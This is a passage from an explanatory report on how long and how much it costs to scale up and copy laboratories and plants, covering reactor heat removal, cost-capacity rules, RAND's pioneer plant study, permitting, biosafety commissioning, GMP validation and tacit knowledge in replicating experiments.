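The heat produced grows in proportion to the vessel's volume, but the area of the cooled wall grows more slowly. A vessel with 1,000 times the volume has a tenth as much wall area per litre, so the operators have to add the ingredient more slowly to keep the temperature steady. The table assumes vessels as tall as they are wide, with each square metre of side wall removing 6 kilowatts.

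| Volume | Width | Cooled wall per litre | Shortest time to add the ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 11 cm | 370 sq cm | 15 minutes |
| 100 litres | 50 cm | 80 sq cm | 70 minutes |
| 1,000 litres | 1.1 m | 37 sq cm | 2.5 hours |
| 10,000 litres | 2.3 m | 17 sq cm | 5.4 hours |

Over five hours, the product has far more time to break down or react further. Mixing is also slower in a large tank, where a stirrer may need a minute to do what takes a few seconds in a flask. Until the liquid is blended, the added ingredient is too concentrated near the inlet, which can create by-products. Engineers can pump the liquid through an external cooler, but Gertenbach and Cooper warn that solids may form as the liquid cools and plug the cooler.

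A bench chemist uses fresh solvent every time, so a single experiment can't show how impurities build up in a commercial plant, which has to reuse its solvent. If each pass adds 0.1% of an impurity and the operators replace 2% of the solvent between passes, the impurity after n passes is 5% × (1 − 0.98^n). It rises from 0.1% after the first pass towards 5%, fifty times the level in the bench experiment.

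Other problems come from the equipment. Deposits build up on hot surfaces (fouling) and block the flow of heat. Hard particles wear away pumps and valves. Steel can corrode or release metals that spoil the reaction, whereas laboratory glass rarely does either.

Powders are especially hard to handle. When the Australian company Calix tested an iron-making process in a pilot plant in 2022, gas carried fine powder out of the reactor. The *Pilot Plant Study Report*, published by Australia's renewable energy agency, ARENA, describes upgrades that returned much more of the powder, although some operating conditions still reduced the amount collected.

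Arithmetic can sometimes reveal a scale-up problem without a pilot plant. Researchers who make fuel from algae often concentrate the cells in a centrifuge. Gertenbach and Cooper calculate that a plant making 25 million gallons of fuel a year would have to process 320,000 gallons of pond water a minute. At the costs they cite, centrifuging alone would add roughly $25–40 to each gallon of fuel.

### A fermentation from flask to 25,000 litres

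Processes that use microbes need extra time, because the microbes have to multiply before they can fill a large tank. Operators usually grow them through a series of vessels, each perhaps 20 times the size of the last. If the cells double every three hours, each 20-fold step takes about 13 hours. The example runs below include these steps and three days of production.

| Vessel | Volume | Length of one run |
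|---|---|---|
| Shake flask | 0.15 litres | 3 days |
| Bench fermenter | 3 litres | 4 days |
| Pilot fermenter | 1,250 litres | 5 days |
| Demonstration fermenter | 25,000 litres | 5.5 days |

The volume grows more than 150,000-fold, but the run takes less than twice as long. If the team needed ten successive runs in each of the two small vessels and five in each of the large ones, the fermentations would take about four months. Analysis, repairs and any wait for a tank would add to that.

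Cells in a large tank drift between sugar-rich liquid near the feed pipe and places with almost no sugar, and they may respond by making something other than the intended product. They also need oxygen, and an active 25,000-litre culture can give off around 300 kilowatts of heat. Gertenbach and Cooper note that researchers often develop a microbe on clean laboratory sugar, then find that impurities in sugar from wood slow it down or that other microbes compete with it.

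### The six-tenths rule

Engineers estimate the cost of a larger plant from the cost of a smaller one with the formula C₂/C₁ = (Q₂/Q₁)^E, where C is cost and Q is capacity. With the traditional exponent of 0.6, a plant with ten times the capacity costs 10^0.6, or about four times as much. This is partly because the amount of steel in a tank grows with its surface area, while its capacity grows with its volume. A plant ten times larger also doesn't need ten times as many operators' desks or control systems.

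The exponent varies a good deal. Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from first principles* (2000) gives a usual range of 0.6–0.75. Seoul National University's *Estimation of Capital Costs*, a set of lecture slides, gives 0.5–0.85 for chemical plants in general and 0.8–0.9 for those with a lot of gas compression machinery.

| Exponent | Cost of ten times the capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times |
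| 0.6 | 4.0 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times |

An exponent of 1 applies when capacity can grow only by adding identical units, such as electrolysis cells. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* recommends estimating each part of a plant separately and blending the results. If half of a plant's cost follows the six-tenths rule and the other half pays for identical cells, a plant with ten times the capacity costs seven times as much.

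Under the rule, a pilot plant with a thousandth of the capacity of a $500 million factory would cost about $8 million, or 16 times as much per tonne of capacity. The actual cost may be higher, because a sensor costs about the same on a narrow pipe as on a wide one and a pilot plant needs more sensors.

### Why buy ten small plants

Ten copies of a pilot plant cost about ten times as much as one, while a single plant with the same total capacity costs about four times as much. A factory owner would choose the single plant, but a researcher might prefer the copies because a pilot plant of any size usually tests one set of conditions at a time. Ten copies can test ten temperatures or catalysts at once, so each test ties up a quarter as much capital as it would in the large plant. If one copy breaks down, the other nine keep running.

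Making the plants smaller saves even more. By the six-tenths rule, ten plants at a tenth of the original size together cost only 2.5 times as much as the original. But they can't be too small, because lumps of ore have to fit through the feeder and narrow pipes plug easily. Ten small tanks also may not show whether a 10,000-litre tank can get rid of its heat.

Repeating a design also lowers the cost per plant. Weber and Snowden-Swan estimate in *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise* that the saving is up to about 10% for each doubling in the number of plants built on site. They also cite a survey of more than 40 chemical processes in which costs fell by about 20% per doubling, though that figure includes the effect of experience from running the plants. At 10%, ten plants would together cost 8 times as much as the first, and at 20%, 6.3 times as much.

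A long production run could save much more. Weber and Snowden-Swan estimate that the first small plant for turning sewage sludge or manure into oil would cost $1.66 million, and that the 1,500th would cost $547,000 at the lower learning rate or $158,000 at the higher one. They call the inputs highly uncertain. Better evidence comes from equipment that removes sulphur from power station fumes. Its capital cost fell by about 12% with each doubling of installed capacity, over a 30-fold increase in capacity.

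These savings depend on someone learning from the earlier copies. A crash programme that orders all ten on the same day would get the bulk discount, but would probably repeat the same design mistakes in every copy.

### RAND's study of pioneer plants

The formula works best for processes that engineers already understand. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied newer processes in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. They collected about 400 facts on each of 44 commercial plants in the United States and Canada from 34 companies.

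They compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the owner wanted. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost. Estimates made as the companies finished defining the project averaged 78%, and those made near the end of detailed engineering averaged 93%.

Outside events explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate, though companies often blamed them for overruns. The rest came from within the project. Estimates were least accurate when the process was new or complicated, when impurities had caused trouble during development, or when the company knew little about the site.

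The plants also produced less than their owners expected. The usual target was at least 85% of design capacity, and 22 of the 43 plants with production data missed it in months 7 to 12 after start-up. The average was 72%. Plants handling mainly solids averaged 49%, compared with 84% for those handling liquids and gases.

Four features predicted output well enough for Merrow and colleagues to write a formula:

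Output (% of design) = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially. B is the percentage of the heat and material balances, the sums of what flows into and out of each step, that came from data on earlier plants. W is the difficulty of handling waste, from 0 to 5, and S is 1 for a solids plant and 0 for any other. A solids plant with two new steps, half its balances known from earlier plants and a waste score of 2 should reach about 57% of design capacity. The same plant handling liquids should reach 75%.

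The formula explained 90% of the variation between plants, but this probably overstates the formula's accuracy, because Merrow and colleagues used the same plants to pick the four features from a long list and to test the formula. The companies also chose which plants to submit, under guidelines that favoured large and innovative ones, so 72% isn't the average for all new plants.

Surprisingly, the study found no link between using pilot facilities and either costs or output. Much of the data on pilots was missing. Companies may also build pilots mainly for the processes that worry them most, which would hide the benefit.

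### Later evidence

The mining industry's record is more favourable to pilot plants. Gertenbach and Cooper summarise a 1998 review by the metallurgist Terry McNulty of 41 mining and inorganic chemical projects. The best 23 passed 90% of design capacity within six months, and companies had typically run thorough pilot tests of their risky steps. Three of the worst seven closed within three years. Where companies had run pilots for the worst seven, they had used them to make product samples and hadn't checked how the process behaved.

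*The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025), from the engineering company Hatch, also lists rushed design and construction among the traits of the poor performers. McNulty identified these traits already knowing how the projects had turned out, and a well-run company may both test carefully and start up smoothly, so the pilot plants may explain only part of the success. The collection has since grown to more than 150 projects, and Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026) reports that a quarter of start-ups still fail.

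Merrow, one of the original RAND researchers, made the largest check. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) uses nearly 1,300 innovative projects from the database of IPA, a consulting company that Merrow runs. Each new step added an average of 3.1% to the overrun, while companies raised their reserve for surprises by only 0.3%. Merrow measures overruns from the final go-ahead, so they are smaller than the gaps RAND found in the earliest estimates.

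Merrow finds that each new connection between familiar steps cuts output in months 7 to 12 by 4.7% of design capacity and adds half a month to start-up. The 1981 RAND study, which covered far fewer projects, found no separate effect on output. Merrow's result matters for AI-designed processes because a process assembled entirely from proven steps can look safer than it is.

New technology had no apparent effect on how long projects took to carry out. Merrow thinks this is because companies give such projects priority. Nearly half of those with significantly new technology were allowed to spend extra to finish sooner, compared with about 30% of all projects. Extra spending can apparently offset some of the delay in construction, but it doesn't make the finished plant work.

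Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, plausibly attributed the poor record of solids plants mainly to mechanical problems, such as abrasion and materials handling, more than to chemistry. A small crusher may produce a different mix of particle sizes from a large one, so results from even a careful pilot can be misleading.

### Two fermentation plants under construction

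BioMADE, an American nonprofit, is building a network of pilot plants that companies can use to scale up fermentation and related processes. Its first two projects differ in size, but both should take about two years or more.

| | Maple Grove, Minnesota | Iowa State University |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $132 million | about $40 million |
| Building | Conversion, 122,000 sq ft | New construction |
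| Site announced | April 2025 | By August 2025 |
| Ground broken | – | November 2025 |
| Main contractor reported | April 2026 | – |
| Expected opening | 2027 | Late 2027 |

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Nonprofit BioMADE picks Maple Grove for its $132M flagship plant* (2025) reported BioMADE's first site in April 2025. The plant will have two 25,000-litre fermenters, according to Manufacturing USA's *BioMADE Finalizes $132M National Security Investment in Demonstration-Scale Biomanufacturing Facility in Minnesota*. The $132 million cost is about $1,080 per square foot, or $2,640 per litre of capacity in those two fermenters, though it also covers the rest of the facility.

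MinneapoliMedia's *Maple Grove Says BioMADE ‘Great Fit’ For Gravel Mining Area* describes the building as vacant for more than a year, so BioMADE didn't have to wait for one to be built. Even so, a year passed between the site announcement and the news that Burns & McDonnell would design and build the plant (Indian Chemical News, *Burns & McDonnell to lead EPC services for new BioMADE pilot facility*, 2026). BioMADE's law firm, Stinson (2025), had given 2027 as the opening date, which leaves the contractor 8 to 20 months. The shorter end of that range looks unlikely unless much of the design was already done.

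BioMADE named Iowa as one of six finalists in 2024, according to the state website Opportunity Iowa (2025). Iowa State University (2025) held the groundbreaking on 14 November 2025 but scheduled both engineering and construction for 2026 and 2027. A project time measured from groundbreaking would therefore include the design stage, which most construction figures leave out.

Neither plant has opened, so both dates are forecasts. In the RAND sample, companies planned about three and a half months for start-up and took seven on average. Most finished within four months, but a few took much longer, and one took 34 months.

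### Skids and rented plants

A skid is a steel frame that holds part of a plant, such as a reactor with its pumps, pipes and sensors. A workshop can build and test it while other builders prepare the site. If preparing the site takes ten months and assembling the equipment there takes another six, the plant is ready after 16 months. If a workshop builds the skids during those ten months and crews then connect them in two months, the plant is ready after 12. The skids have to fit on a lorry, and they still need power, steam and drains when they arrive.

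Renting can be faster still. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering expects Maple Grove to serve companies that need pilot equipment but don't want to pay for their own plant. The Iowa plant will also charge by use. In 2012 the American company Genomatica borrowed a commercial fermentation plant in Tennessee and made about 2,000 tonnes of butanediol, an ingredient of plastics, in five weeks.

A customer renting a pilot plant has to wait for a free slot and may have to bring any unusual equipment. If the plant lacks the recycling loop, the customer can't find out what would build up in that loop. Renting adds to the world's experimental capacity only if the plant would otherwise have stood idle.

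Some companies skip a stage instead. A separate Chemical Engineering article on scale-up notes that start-ups short of cash often accept larger jumps in size, and more technical risk, to start selling sooner.

### How long a plant has to run

Once a pilot plant works, it must still run for some time before anyone can trust its results. A campaign is a continuous period of operation for one purpose. Skids and rented tanks shorten the buildout before a campaign, but not the campaign itself.

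In the made-up reaction, the recycled solvent reaches 95% of its final impurity level after 148 passes, which take seven weeks at eight hours each. Ten copies of the plant would also take seven weeks, but engineers could use them to test ten ways of cleaning the solvent at once. Engineers can sometimes save time by adding the impurity on the first day, but only if they already know what it is.

A team can collect evidence of reliability faster by running fermenters in parallel. If 30 independent batches all succeed, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. One fermenter that starts a batch every four days needs 120 days to run 30 batches, while ten fermenters need 12. Regulators require further runs for medicines.

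When the first campaign reveals a fault, the engineers have to change the plant and run it again. Five seven-week campaigns in a row take eight months, plus the time for the changes. The composition of crops can vary with the harvest, so engineers may need a full year of deliveries to test a plant that has to cope with a full year's variation.

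## Permits, biosafety certification and validation

The hypothetical schedule in the first section allowed two months for a building permit and five for operating permits, and the operating permits didn't delay the project. Chip factories, laboratories for dangerous microbes and pharmaceutical plants need further approvals, some of which have taken years. More officials or better rules can shorten the paperwork and the queues, but physical tests are harder to speed up.

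### Air permits for large plants

Under New Source Review (NSR), a US Clean Air Act programme, a company needs a permit before it starts building a large new source of air pollution. A plant counts as large if it could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry, though the threshold is sometimes lower where the air is already polluted. *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposal from the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists these thresholds. A hundred US tons a year is about 250 kilograms a day, far more than an ordinary laboratory's fume hoods release. Smaller sources may need a simpler permit or none.

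The applicant has to model how the pollutants will spread and analyse which equipment could control them. State or local officials usually decide on the permit after meetings and public comment, and EPA can comment on the draft. The process often takes a year or more, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's note *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026).

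PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*, a 2017 report by President Obama's science advisers, puts the whole air-permitting process at 12–18 months for some large projects. That process can include a second permit to operate the plant. The average American fab schedule in the section on cleanrooms left only about eight months for permits and design together. Either 12–18 months is the slow end of the range, or companies apply for permits before the schedule is usually counted as starting.

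Most of the time it takes to get a permit seems to go on paperwork and queueing. *America on Hold* (2026), a survey of 187 manufacturers by the Foundation for American Innovation and the National Association of Manufacturers, estimated that permits of all kinds took an average of 10 months to be approved. As causes of delay, 46% of respondents named back-and-forth to complete the application, 41% the agency's workload, and only 32% required studies, such as air modelling or surveys of protected species. The manufacturers' association lobbies for faster permits, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so 10 months could be too high. The order of the causes is more believable, because companies had little reason to blame their own applications.

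Since 1978 EPA has barred companies from laying foundations or underground pipes for such a plant before they have a permit, though they may clear the site and order equipment. EPA worried that officials would find it hard to refuse a company that already had "equity in the ground". In September 2025 it relaxed this rule, telling Maricopa County, Arizona, that the county could let the chipmaker TSMC build the shell of a fab before getting a permit, as long as TSMC didn't install polluting equipment or lay its foundations. In May 2026 EPA proposed a similar rule for the whole country, which it had apparently not made final by early December.

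If a permit takes 14 months, the shell 10 months and the remaining work 14 months, building the shell while waiting for the permit cuts the total from 38 months to 28. The company loses what it spent on the shell if officials refuse the permit.

Oregon saves time by capping each site's total emissions and letting a company that stays under the cap change its equipment without much further review. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, cites an estimate that this saved Intel "hundreds of business days". A cap saves little time on the first building on a new site, but it could be very useful for a prototyping line, where engineers keep changing the process.

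### Environmental review and the reforms of 2026

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects that they fund or permit, or that use federal land. A privately funded laboratory on private land can often avoid it. According to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, about 90% of proposals fall into categories that agencies exclude from detailed study, but fabs don't. A fab subject to NEPA needs at least an environmental assessment, an overview of the likely effects. If the agency expects significant harm, it must write a much longer environmental impact statement and invite public comment.

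Environmental impact statements took an average of 4.5 years between 2013 and 2018. The national average has since fallen to 2.2 years. The 57 statements that agencies finished for manufacturing projects between 2016 and 2025 took longer, with an average of 4.1 years and a median of 2.9. Agencies finished fewer than six of these a year, so very few manufacturers need one.

Federal subsidies brought many more fabs under NEPA from 2022. Congress exempted many of them in October 2024, including those under construction by the end of that year. The memory-chip maker Micron still went through a full environmental impact statement for its site near Syracuse, New York. It announced the project in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, though design and financing took up some of that time. A 2023 law gives agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an assessment,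 with extensions.

Two more reforms came in the first days of December 2026, the first of which concerns water-quality certification. A state can block a federal permit by refusing to certify that a project's discharges will meet water-quality requirements. Among surveyed manufacturers that needed approvals, about half needed this certificate. EPA (2026) announced a final rule on these reviews on 2 December. States must finish within a year and can no longer gain time by having a company withdraw and refile its request, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

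The next day President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of the process for federal energy and infrastructure projects. The act cuts the time in which opponents can sue over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that it also expands federal authority over interstate power lines. Gearino and Lavelle's *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (2026) reports that many environmental groups warned of disaster.

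The new law will have little effect on most laboratories' own permits. It may help them indirectly by speeding up grid expansion, because a laboratory or fab that needs a lot more electricity sometimes has to wait for the grid to expand.

Smaller plants could gain more from EPA's July 2026 proposal to change the public-participation rules for minor air permits (reported by the law firm Bracewell, 2026). Large pilot plants are more likely to need a minor permit than a major one.

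### Containment levels and how engineers test them

US guidelines divide biological laboratories into four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on open benches with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for microbes of moderate risk, such as salmonella, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for anything that might create a fine spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when someone breathes them in, such as tuberculosis bacteria, so fans keep air flowing inwards through two sets of doors. Level 4 is for deadly microbes, such as the Ebola virus, that often have no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves in sealed cabinets.

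When commissioning a level 3 or 4 laboratory, engineers try to make the containment fail before any dangerous microbes arrive. They switch off fans and cut the power to check that air never flows out of the laboratory. They also release a harmless mist upstream of the exhaust filters and scan the other side for leaks. In the most tightly sealed rooms, a common test is to lower the pressure by 500 pascals and check that the room loses no more than half of that difference in 20 minutes.

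A heated tank sterilizes the laboratory's liquid waste. To test the tank, staff run heat-resistant bacterial spores through a cycle and then try to grow them, which takes several days. If a spore survives or a door seal leaks, staff have to make a repair and test again. Commissioning usually takes months at biosafety level 3 and often takes a year or more at level 4.

The United States has no general licence for such laboratories, but anyone who wants to hold a microbe or toxin from the federal "select agent" list must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. Their inspectors visit the building and check its test records, and the FBI checks the staff. The institution's biosafety committee also has to approve the work, and in some cities the health department does too. Staff can train and write procedures during commissioning, but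 the inspection has to wait until the building is finished.

The tests also reduce capacity later, because staff must repeat many of them every year. A level 4 laboratory that closes six weeks a year for tests and maintenance loses 12% of its working time.

### Boston's ten-year wait

Boston University built its level 4 laboratory, part of the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, in about the time it takes to build an average American fab, but getting permission to use it took far longer.

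| Date | Event | Months after construction began |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Construction begins | 0 |
| September 2008 | Builders finish | 30 |
| 2012 | Level 2 research begins | 70–81 |
| December 2016 | CDC approves level 4 work | 129 |
| December 2017 | Boston's health commission approves it | 141 |
| August 2018 | Level 4 research begins | 149 |

The site is in a densely populated part of the city, and residents sued. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that the state's environmental review was inadequate. The same year, a National Research Council panel found serious faults in a risk study by the National Institutes of Health, which was paying for much of the building. A new study was not finished until 2012, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2014. Physical testing can explain only a small part of the ten years between the end of construction and the first level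 4 work.

A better risk study before construction might have saved several years. Boston is also some evidence against EPA's old worry that "equity in the ground", meaning money already spent on construction, would pressure officials to approve a project. Officials there didn't approve the lab quickly, even though the finished building had cost about $200 million.

### Kansas and the risk to cattle

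The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is for research on animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. The US government chose the site in January 2009, but construction of the main laboratory didn't start until May 2015. The opening ceremony was in May 2023, but staff still expected to wait more than a year before they could work with dangerous microbes.

Most of the delay before construction came from arguments about safety and money. An escape of foot-and-mouth virus in cattle country could be extremely expensive, so Congress held back funds until the government had studied the risk. According to a National Research Council committee, the first study, in 2010, implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. The designers strengthened the building, in part to withstand tornadoes, and a second study in 2012 put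 the chance at 0.11%, which the committee thought was too optimistic.

The cost rose from an early estimate of about $450 million to $1.25 billion, and Congress took several years to provide the money. The COVID-19 pandemic later slowed construction and commissioning. Part of the eight years was probably unavoidable, because the building needs large sealed rooms for live cattle, and engineers must test each one.

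These two projects are the best guide to what would happen if someone tried to build many level 4 laboratories quickly, but they are not typical of laboratory projects in general. Level 4 laboratories are rare and attract much more opposition than ordinary ones. A university can often add a level 3 room to an existing building in a year or two.

### How a medicine plant proves that it works

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) requires documented proof that a medicine plant works. For equipment, the proof usually has three stages. Installation qualification checks that each machine matches its specification and has the right pipes and power supply, and that its gauges are calibrated. Operational qualification checks that the machine works across its whole range, for example that a tank can hold any temperature between its limits. Performance qualification checks that the machine keeps working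 under normal production conditions.

The company then makes several consecutive batches at full scale, all of which have to meet the specification. Companies customarily make three, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't set a number. If each batch takes one week to make and four weeks to test, making the three back to back takes seven weeks, including testing. Waiting for each batch's results before starting the next would take 15 weeks.

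For injected medicines, the company also tests whether microbes can get into the vials. Staff fill vials with nutrient broth instead of medicine, keep them warm for 14 days and look for growth. A new filling line normally has to pass three such runs. More money can pay for more inspectors, but it can't shorten the 14-day incubation.

The regulator reviews the records and may inspect the plant. The FDA aims to review a major change, such as moving production of an approved medicine to a new site, within four months. A presidential order of May 2025 cites industry estimates that a new plant takes 5 to 10 years, including construction and approvals.

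### Marburg in six months

BioNTech, the German company that developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer, took just over six months to convert a plant in Marburg. The vaccine's active ingredient is messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that causes the body's cells to make a viral protein.

| Month | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | BioNTech agrees to buy the plant from the drug maker Novartis |
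| October | It completes the purchase at the end of the month |
| November and December | Staff refit the cleanrooms, then install and test the mRNA equipment |
| January 2021 | The regional authority permits production |
| February | Staff start the first batch of mRNA on the 10th |
| March | The European Medicines Agency approves the site on the 26th |
| April | The first doses from Marburg reach the market |

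The biggest saving was that the Marburg plant already made medicines under GMP. It had cleanrooms, purified water, a quality-control department and about 300 trained people. Like the tenant of a finished laboratory suite, BioNTech mostly had to bring in different equipment.

The process was also easy to move. Enzymes make mRNA in a tank without living cells, so nobody had to spend weeks growing a culture. One batch held enough mRNA for about eight million doses. BioNTech and Pfizer already ran the process elsewhere, so Marburg's staff only had to show that their plant made the same product.

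European regulators reviewed the data as it arrived and approved the site 44 days after the first batch began. Outside a pandemic, a company would probably have waited months longer. BioNTech also agreed to buy the plant about eight weeks before trial results showed that its vaccine worked, a risk that many vaccine makers took that year.

The time the Marburg conversion took is a good estimate for converting a similar working plant to a known process when everyone is in a hurry. It is a poor guide to how long an empty site or an untried process would take. The plant was due to make up to 750 million doses a year, so even one conversion added a lot of capacity.

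### FDA's PreCheck programme

In August 2025 the FDA announced PreCheck, a programme to speed up new medicine plants in the United States. Companies usually learn what inspectors think of a plant only after building it, when moving a wall or an air duct is expensive. Under PreCheck, the FDA gives advice during design, construction and preparation for production. Companies can also put a plant's details in a master file, which reviewers can reuse for each medicine made there.

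Under PreCheck, FDA then discusses the manufacturing part of an application before the company submits it. This should reduce the back-and-forth that manufacturers complain about with other permits, but it won't shorten the broth tests or the consecutive batches. FDA can't show how much time PreCheck saves until plants have gone through the whole process.

### Research that needs none of these approvals

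Much research needs none of these three kinds of approval. Most chemistry and materials laboratories release too little pollution to need a major air permit, handle no dangerous microbes and make nothing that people will swallow or inject. Much biology at biosafety levels 1 and 2 also needs none of them. The protein experiments that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's robots, for example, used a bacterial extract, with no living cells in the plates.

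Drug companies can do most of their early research without following good manufacturing practice (GMP). GMP applies when a company makes a medicine for people, including volunteers in a trial. Separate quality rules apply earlier, to safety studies in animals.

These laboratories still need building permits, and fire codes limit how much solvent they can keep, especially on upper floors. The approval times in the first section are a better guide for them than the Boston or Kansas cases. An AI that designs new battery materials could have far more laboratories in a couple of years without any change in the law, whereas one that designs vaccines would eventually need a GMP plant.

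### What the checks prevent

Several accidents show why the checks exist. In 1981, officials in San Jose, California, found that solvent from an underground tank at a Fairchild chip plant had reached a drinking-water well. Further searches found leaks at many other chip and electronics plants nearby, and some of the clean-up has lasted decades.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators thought the virus had most likely leaked from old drains. Commissioning and yearly tests should catch this kind of fault.

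Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore fared worse than BioNTech's in Marburg. It was making ingredients for two COVID-19 vaccines at once, and in early 2021 material from one contaminated a batch of the other. Quality checks found the problem before anyone received the affected doses, and FDA inspectors then found poor cleaning and badly trained staff. According to congressional investigators, the plant lost nearly 400 million doses to quality failures. That is more than six months of Marburg's planned output, so rushing a plant can lose more time than it saves.

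CSIS cites estimates that each year of delay adds up to 5% to the cost of a large project, or about $1 billion for a $20 billion fab. If a useful medicine arrives a year late, the harm to patients can be greater than the financial loss. A long approval isn't necessarily a careful one. Leaving an application in a queue for four months doesn't make anyone safer, while the 20-minute pressure test in a level 4 laboratory can reveal a dangerous leak.

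The best reforms keep the physical tests and shorten the waits before and after them. Agencies could hire more reviewers, give advice before construction and let companies do low-risk work while they wait for approval. AI could help write complete applications and check them, but people would still have to inspect the buildings.

A rapid expansion would make the queues for inspection much longer. If an agency can inspect 100 plants a year and 1,000 apply at once, the last one waits ten years. The agency could review a shared design once and apply the result to every copy, which would save most of the paperwork. Inspectors would still have to visit each copy, because a builder can install a filter badly even if the design is good.

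## Getting the copy to give the same results

Finding out whether a copied laboratory's experiments give the same results as the original's can take much longer than checking that it has the right filters and that its drains don't leak. Several groups of careful scientists have needed a year or more to get their results to agree. One reason is tacit knowledge, skill that practitioners have but do not, or cannot, fully write down.

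### A laser that nobody built from written instructions

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began visiting physicists who were copying a new kind of laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. It uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending very short electrical pulses across the gas instead of along it. The laboratory had a working laser in 1968 and announced it in early 1970.

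According to *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the project's equipment cost £500–2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed researchers at five more in North America. Everyone who got a copy to work had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Several groups had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none that Collins spoke to had succeeded. Most of the British groups learned through a single government defence laboratory, and one North American link began because a physicist had been best man at someone's wedding. Four of the twelve main transfers of know-how involved a long stay in another laboratory.

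Only people who had built the laser could teach others to build it. Researchers twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and failed. Even the experts didn't always know which details mattered. One group's laser worked because of the electrical properties of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant. The experts also gave the impression that the curved metal electrodes had to be extremely precise, and one laboratory found them impossible to make. A second British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

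Teaching also took up the experts' time. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and reported that development stopped for a full year because of the demand for talks and conference appearances. The British defence laboratory became harder to visit as enquiries accumulated.

The need to learn from a working laboratory could also slow a rapid expansion of laboratories. If each working laboratory can teach one new laboratory every six months, a single laboratory becomes 128 after three and a half years. If each can teach five at a time, a single laboratory becomes 216 after eighteen months.

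### Whether better instructions would be enough

Collins argues that learning an experimental skill is like learning a language, and that some of it may be impossible to write down even in principle. One objection is that the physicists had bad instructions. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles always gave enough detail to show that the team had built the laser, but never enough for anyone else to build one. Competing British groups answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

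Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Some, like the importance of the transformer, was unknown, but anyone could have written it down once somebody noticed it. Only the rest has to be passed on in person, and Collins's study can't show how much that is. As Collins points out, the laser was also so new that physicists had learned few of the necessary skills in their training.

A later article on the laser was much better, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. One American group set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, then decided to use a different material for the electrodes. Laboratories could also buy the laser. Two Canadian firms had begun making it, with engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the inventors, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. A laboratory that buys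 an instrument doesn't need the skill to make it, but still has to learn to use it well.

Getting a copy to give the same results can also be hard. Russian physicists published measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and nobody in the West repeated them for about 20 years. Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

Ordinary scientific papers are still poor instructions for repeating experiments. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. None of the papers gave enough detail to design the repeat without asking its authors. These authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or didn't reply. Reviewers checked the new protocols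 in advance, but 67% needed changes once work began. The team repeated only 50 of the experiments.

An AI that learned its methods only from published papers would have the same gaps. A company that copies its own laboratory is much better off, because it has the full records and can order the original staff to help.

### Three disagreements and their causes

Even laboratories that are trying to get the same results can find it difficult. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) describes two cancer laboratories, in Berkeley and Boston, that were separating the cells of human breast tissue. Both used machines that sort cells by their fluorescent labels, but they kept getting different mixtures. Finding the cause took more than a year and required scientists from both laboratories to work side by side. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously to break it up, while the other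 rocked it gently for longer.

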